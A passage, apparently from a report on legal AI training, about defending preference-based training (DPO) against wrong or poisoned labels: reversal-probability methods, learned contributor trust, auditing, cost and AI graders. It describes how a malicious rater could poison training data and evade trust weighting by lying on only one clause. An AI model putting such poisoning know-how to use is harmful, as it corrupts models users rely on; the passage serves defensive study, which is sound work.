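| A random 30% of labels are wrong | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| No labels are wrong, but the developer assumes 30% are | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Deletion removed the first attack's entire effect, since the remaining 0.018 is the same as the effect of deleting 30% of clean data. It worked less well against an attacker who chose labels to push the model towards a particular target. In that case, deletion alone left the model's weights slightly further from the clean ones than ordinary DPO did. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model helped, and deletion then reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

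Yang and colleagues call reversing 30% of labels a severe stress test, and found that with fewer reversed labels the defence can do more harm than the attack. A vendor worried about 50 false items in 10,000, or 0.5%, would face that risk. The defence also removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which in legal work could include the clearest contrasts between a sound memo and a bad one.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate probability of reversal, $\varepsilon$, for each comparison. The estimate depends on the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how clearly the model prefers one to the other. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, the usual DPO factor of $1-p$ on the gradient becomes

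$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

In the earlier limitation-period example, a reviewer clicked "six years" by mistake, $p$ was 0.27, and the factor was 0.73. If the method estimates a 30% chance that the label is reversed, the factor falls to 0.19. At 50% it is zero. At 80% it is about −0.18, so training would push the model back towards the correct "three years".

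But long answers on difficult points may receive a high $\varepsilon$ even when a specialist has labelled them carefully. The method might then discount the expert feedback a legal vendor most needs.

### Learned trust in each contributor

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate the reliability of people instead of labels. Their method gives each contributor $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learns it together with a reward $R$ for each option. The probability that contributor $k$ prefers option $i$ to option $j$ is

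$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)\big).$$

Suppose the learned reward for $i$ is 2 higher than for $j$. A contributor with a trust value of 1 is expected to choose $i$ 88% of the time. Someone with a value of 0 is guessing, so their votes have little effect on training. Someone with a value of −1 is expected to choose $i$ only 12% of the time, so a vote from them for $j$ counts as evidence for $i$ in training.

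The method starts by giving every contributor the same trust value, so the larger group initially determines the direction of the reward. Contributors who agree with that direction then gain trust, and those who consistently oppose it end up with negative trust values. In simulations with ten contributors, the method found the correct direction in about 99% of runs where reliable contributors outnumbered adversarial ones. With one reliable contributor and three adversaries, it failed every time.

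Hosseini and colleagues also used the method to train simulated robots, with four simulated experts, one of whom always gave the opposite of the right answer. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a target. The same training system without trust values almost never succeeded, and the best rival method succeeded about half as often as the new one.

None of this involved language models or lawyers. A legal attacker could also easily get around the method, because it gives each person one trust value across all subjects. In the simulations, an adversary who lied only some of the time ended up with a value near zero or slightly positive. A lawyer who is honest about everything except one exclusion clause would presumably keep a high value, and their false ratings on that clause would count in full.

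In their broader impact statement, Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. When people have legitimately different values, treating persistent disagreement as negative trust could override valid minority views. Suppose four lawyers who act for landlords and one who acts for tenants rate repair clauses. If the tenants' lawyer consistently prefers the clauses the others reject, the method may reverse those ratings and count them as further support for the clauses the landlords' lawyers prefer, which would be worse than ignoring them.

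*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) explains why developers can't avoid this kind of choice by leaving it to an algorithm. Preference training already works as an unstated voting rule, often close to the Borda count, which gives an option points for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Changing the weight of a contributor's ratings changes that vote. A human auditor can ask the tenants' lawyer for a reason, find out which side they act for, and record it so that the tool learns to draft for both sides. It would be safer to use the trust method to choose whose feedback auditors read first.

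### Auditors who share the profession's assumptions

A blind spot that most lawyers share is hard to remove, because adding auditors averages out their individual quirks but not their shared beliefs.

Supporters of audits can reply that lawyers disagree more than this suggests. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script using the same model solution. A script's highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A vendor can use such differences by pairing auditors who normally oppose each other, such as an insurer's lawyer and a policyholder's. The opposing sides in the litigation over 3M's earplugs checked each other's labels for the same reason.

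Auditors can catch some errors regardless of their outlook. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists or whether a contract allows 45 days for payment. For matters of judgment, a vendor could add auditors from outside the profession who see the results of legal work, such as housing advisers. Auditors may still struggle where the whole profession is mistaken, since they have no higher authority to appeal to until a court or legislature changes the law.

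### What auditors may read

Confidentiality is a harder limit, because an auditor must see the request and the answer to tell whether a rating was right, and some vendors' contracts restrict how staff may use both. Barker and colleagues suggest letting as many people as possible inside an organisation view a feedback log, but only a few edit it. In a law firm, such wide access could breach the information barriers between clients.

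A vendor can do part of the audit without the client's text. It needs only a code for each person, a label for the legal issue, and the rating to apply caps and compare contributors. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* leaves the examples with their owner, so a firm could in principle run it on its own machines and tell the vendor only how many labels looked wrong. But the firm would need access to the trained model, which the vendor may not want to give.

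The firm's own lawyers could audit some feedback that outsiders aren't allowed to read, but they may hesitate to mark a senior colleague's rating as wrong.

If auditors see only the feedback that clients have agreed to release, they can't use their sample to judge the rest. Suppose clients withhold 3,000 of 10,000 items, including 25 of the 50 malicious ones. The auditors will never find those 25, even if they read all of the other 7,000. A vendor can avoid this problem by refusing to train on anything that an auditor isn't allowed to read, but it would lose some useful feedback, probably including feedback on much of the most sensitive work.

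### The cost of expert time

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how long each item takes to judge. For *LaunderBench* (2026), volunteers who were not lawyers judged 112 AI answers without knowing which model had written them, in a median of about 2.7 hours, or under a minute and a half per answer. They were not allowed to search the web. A lawyer who has to look up the law will need much longer. At 20 minutes an item, two lawyers who each judged the same 300 items would take 200 hours in total. If they disagreed on a fifth of the items, a third lawyer would need another 20 hours to judge those.

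That is a modest amount of work compared with building a good evaluation set. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours to write and review, or roughly 1,650 hours for all 413. Alexander puts the work on CoCoBench at more than 15,000 hours, including engineers' time. Work on this scale favours large companies. *Thomson Reuters CEO Steve Hasker on the Next Generation of CoCounsel* (Ambrogi, 2026) quotes the chief executive on the 2,700 attorney-editors whose expertise helps to train the company's assistant. A small vendor that can't afford an audit could still use ratings to find faults, while keeping the ratings out of training.

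There is little evidence on how much an audit improves a trained model. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this in mathematics by training a model to reject faulty solutions, with and without first checking the alleged errors in its training data. The check raised the share of faulty solutions the model caught by 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points on three tests. These gains might not persuade a vendor to pay for 220 hours of lawyers' time, but an audit is also meant to prevent rare, serious failures that barely affect an average.

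AI graders would be cheaper, but in the study by Drozdov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys less often than the average attorney did. GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 87.4% of criteria. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, which implies that the average attorney sided with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because each attorney's own vote counts towards it. The 87.4% and 83.4% figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's.

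AI graders also seem to be better at ranking models than at judging single answers. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students scored 323 answers without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. The grader ranked the models in nearly the same order, but it rated only 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the human reviewers rated 41.8% as useful. In *LegalScope*, the correlation between AI and human scores on real cases was 0.70 for the models' averages and 0.31 for individual answers. Sometimes the ranking fails too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o placed the best and worst exam scripts five points apart, while the human examiners' scores differed by 29. Auditors have to decide whether to keep each rating, so a vendor would do better to use an AI grader to choose which items lawyers read than to replace the lawyers with it.
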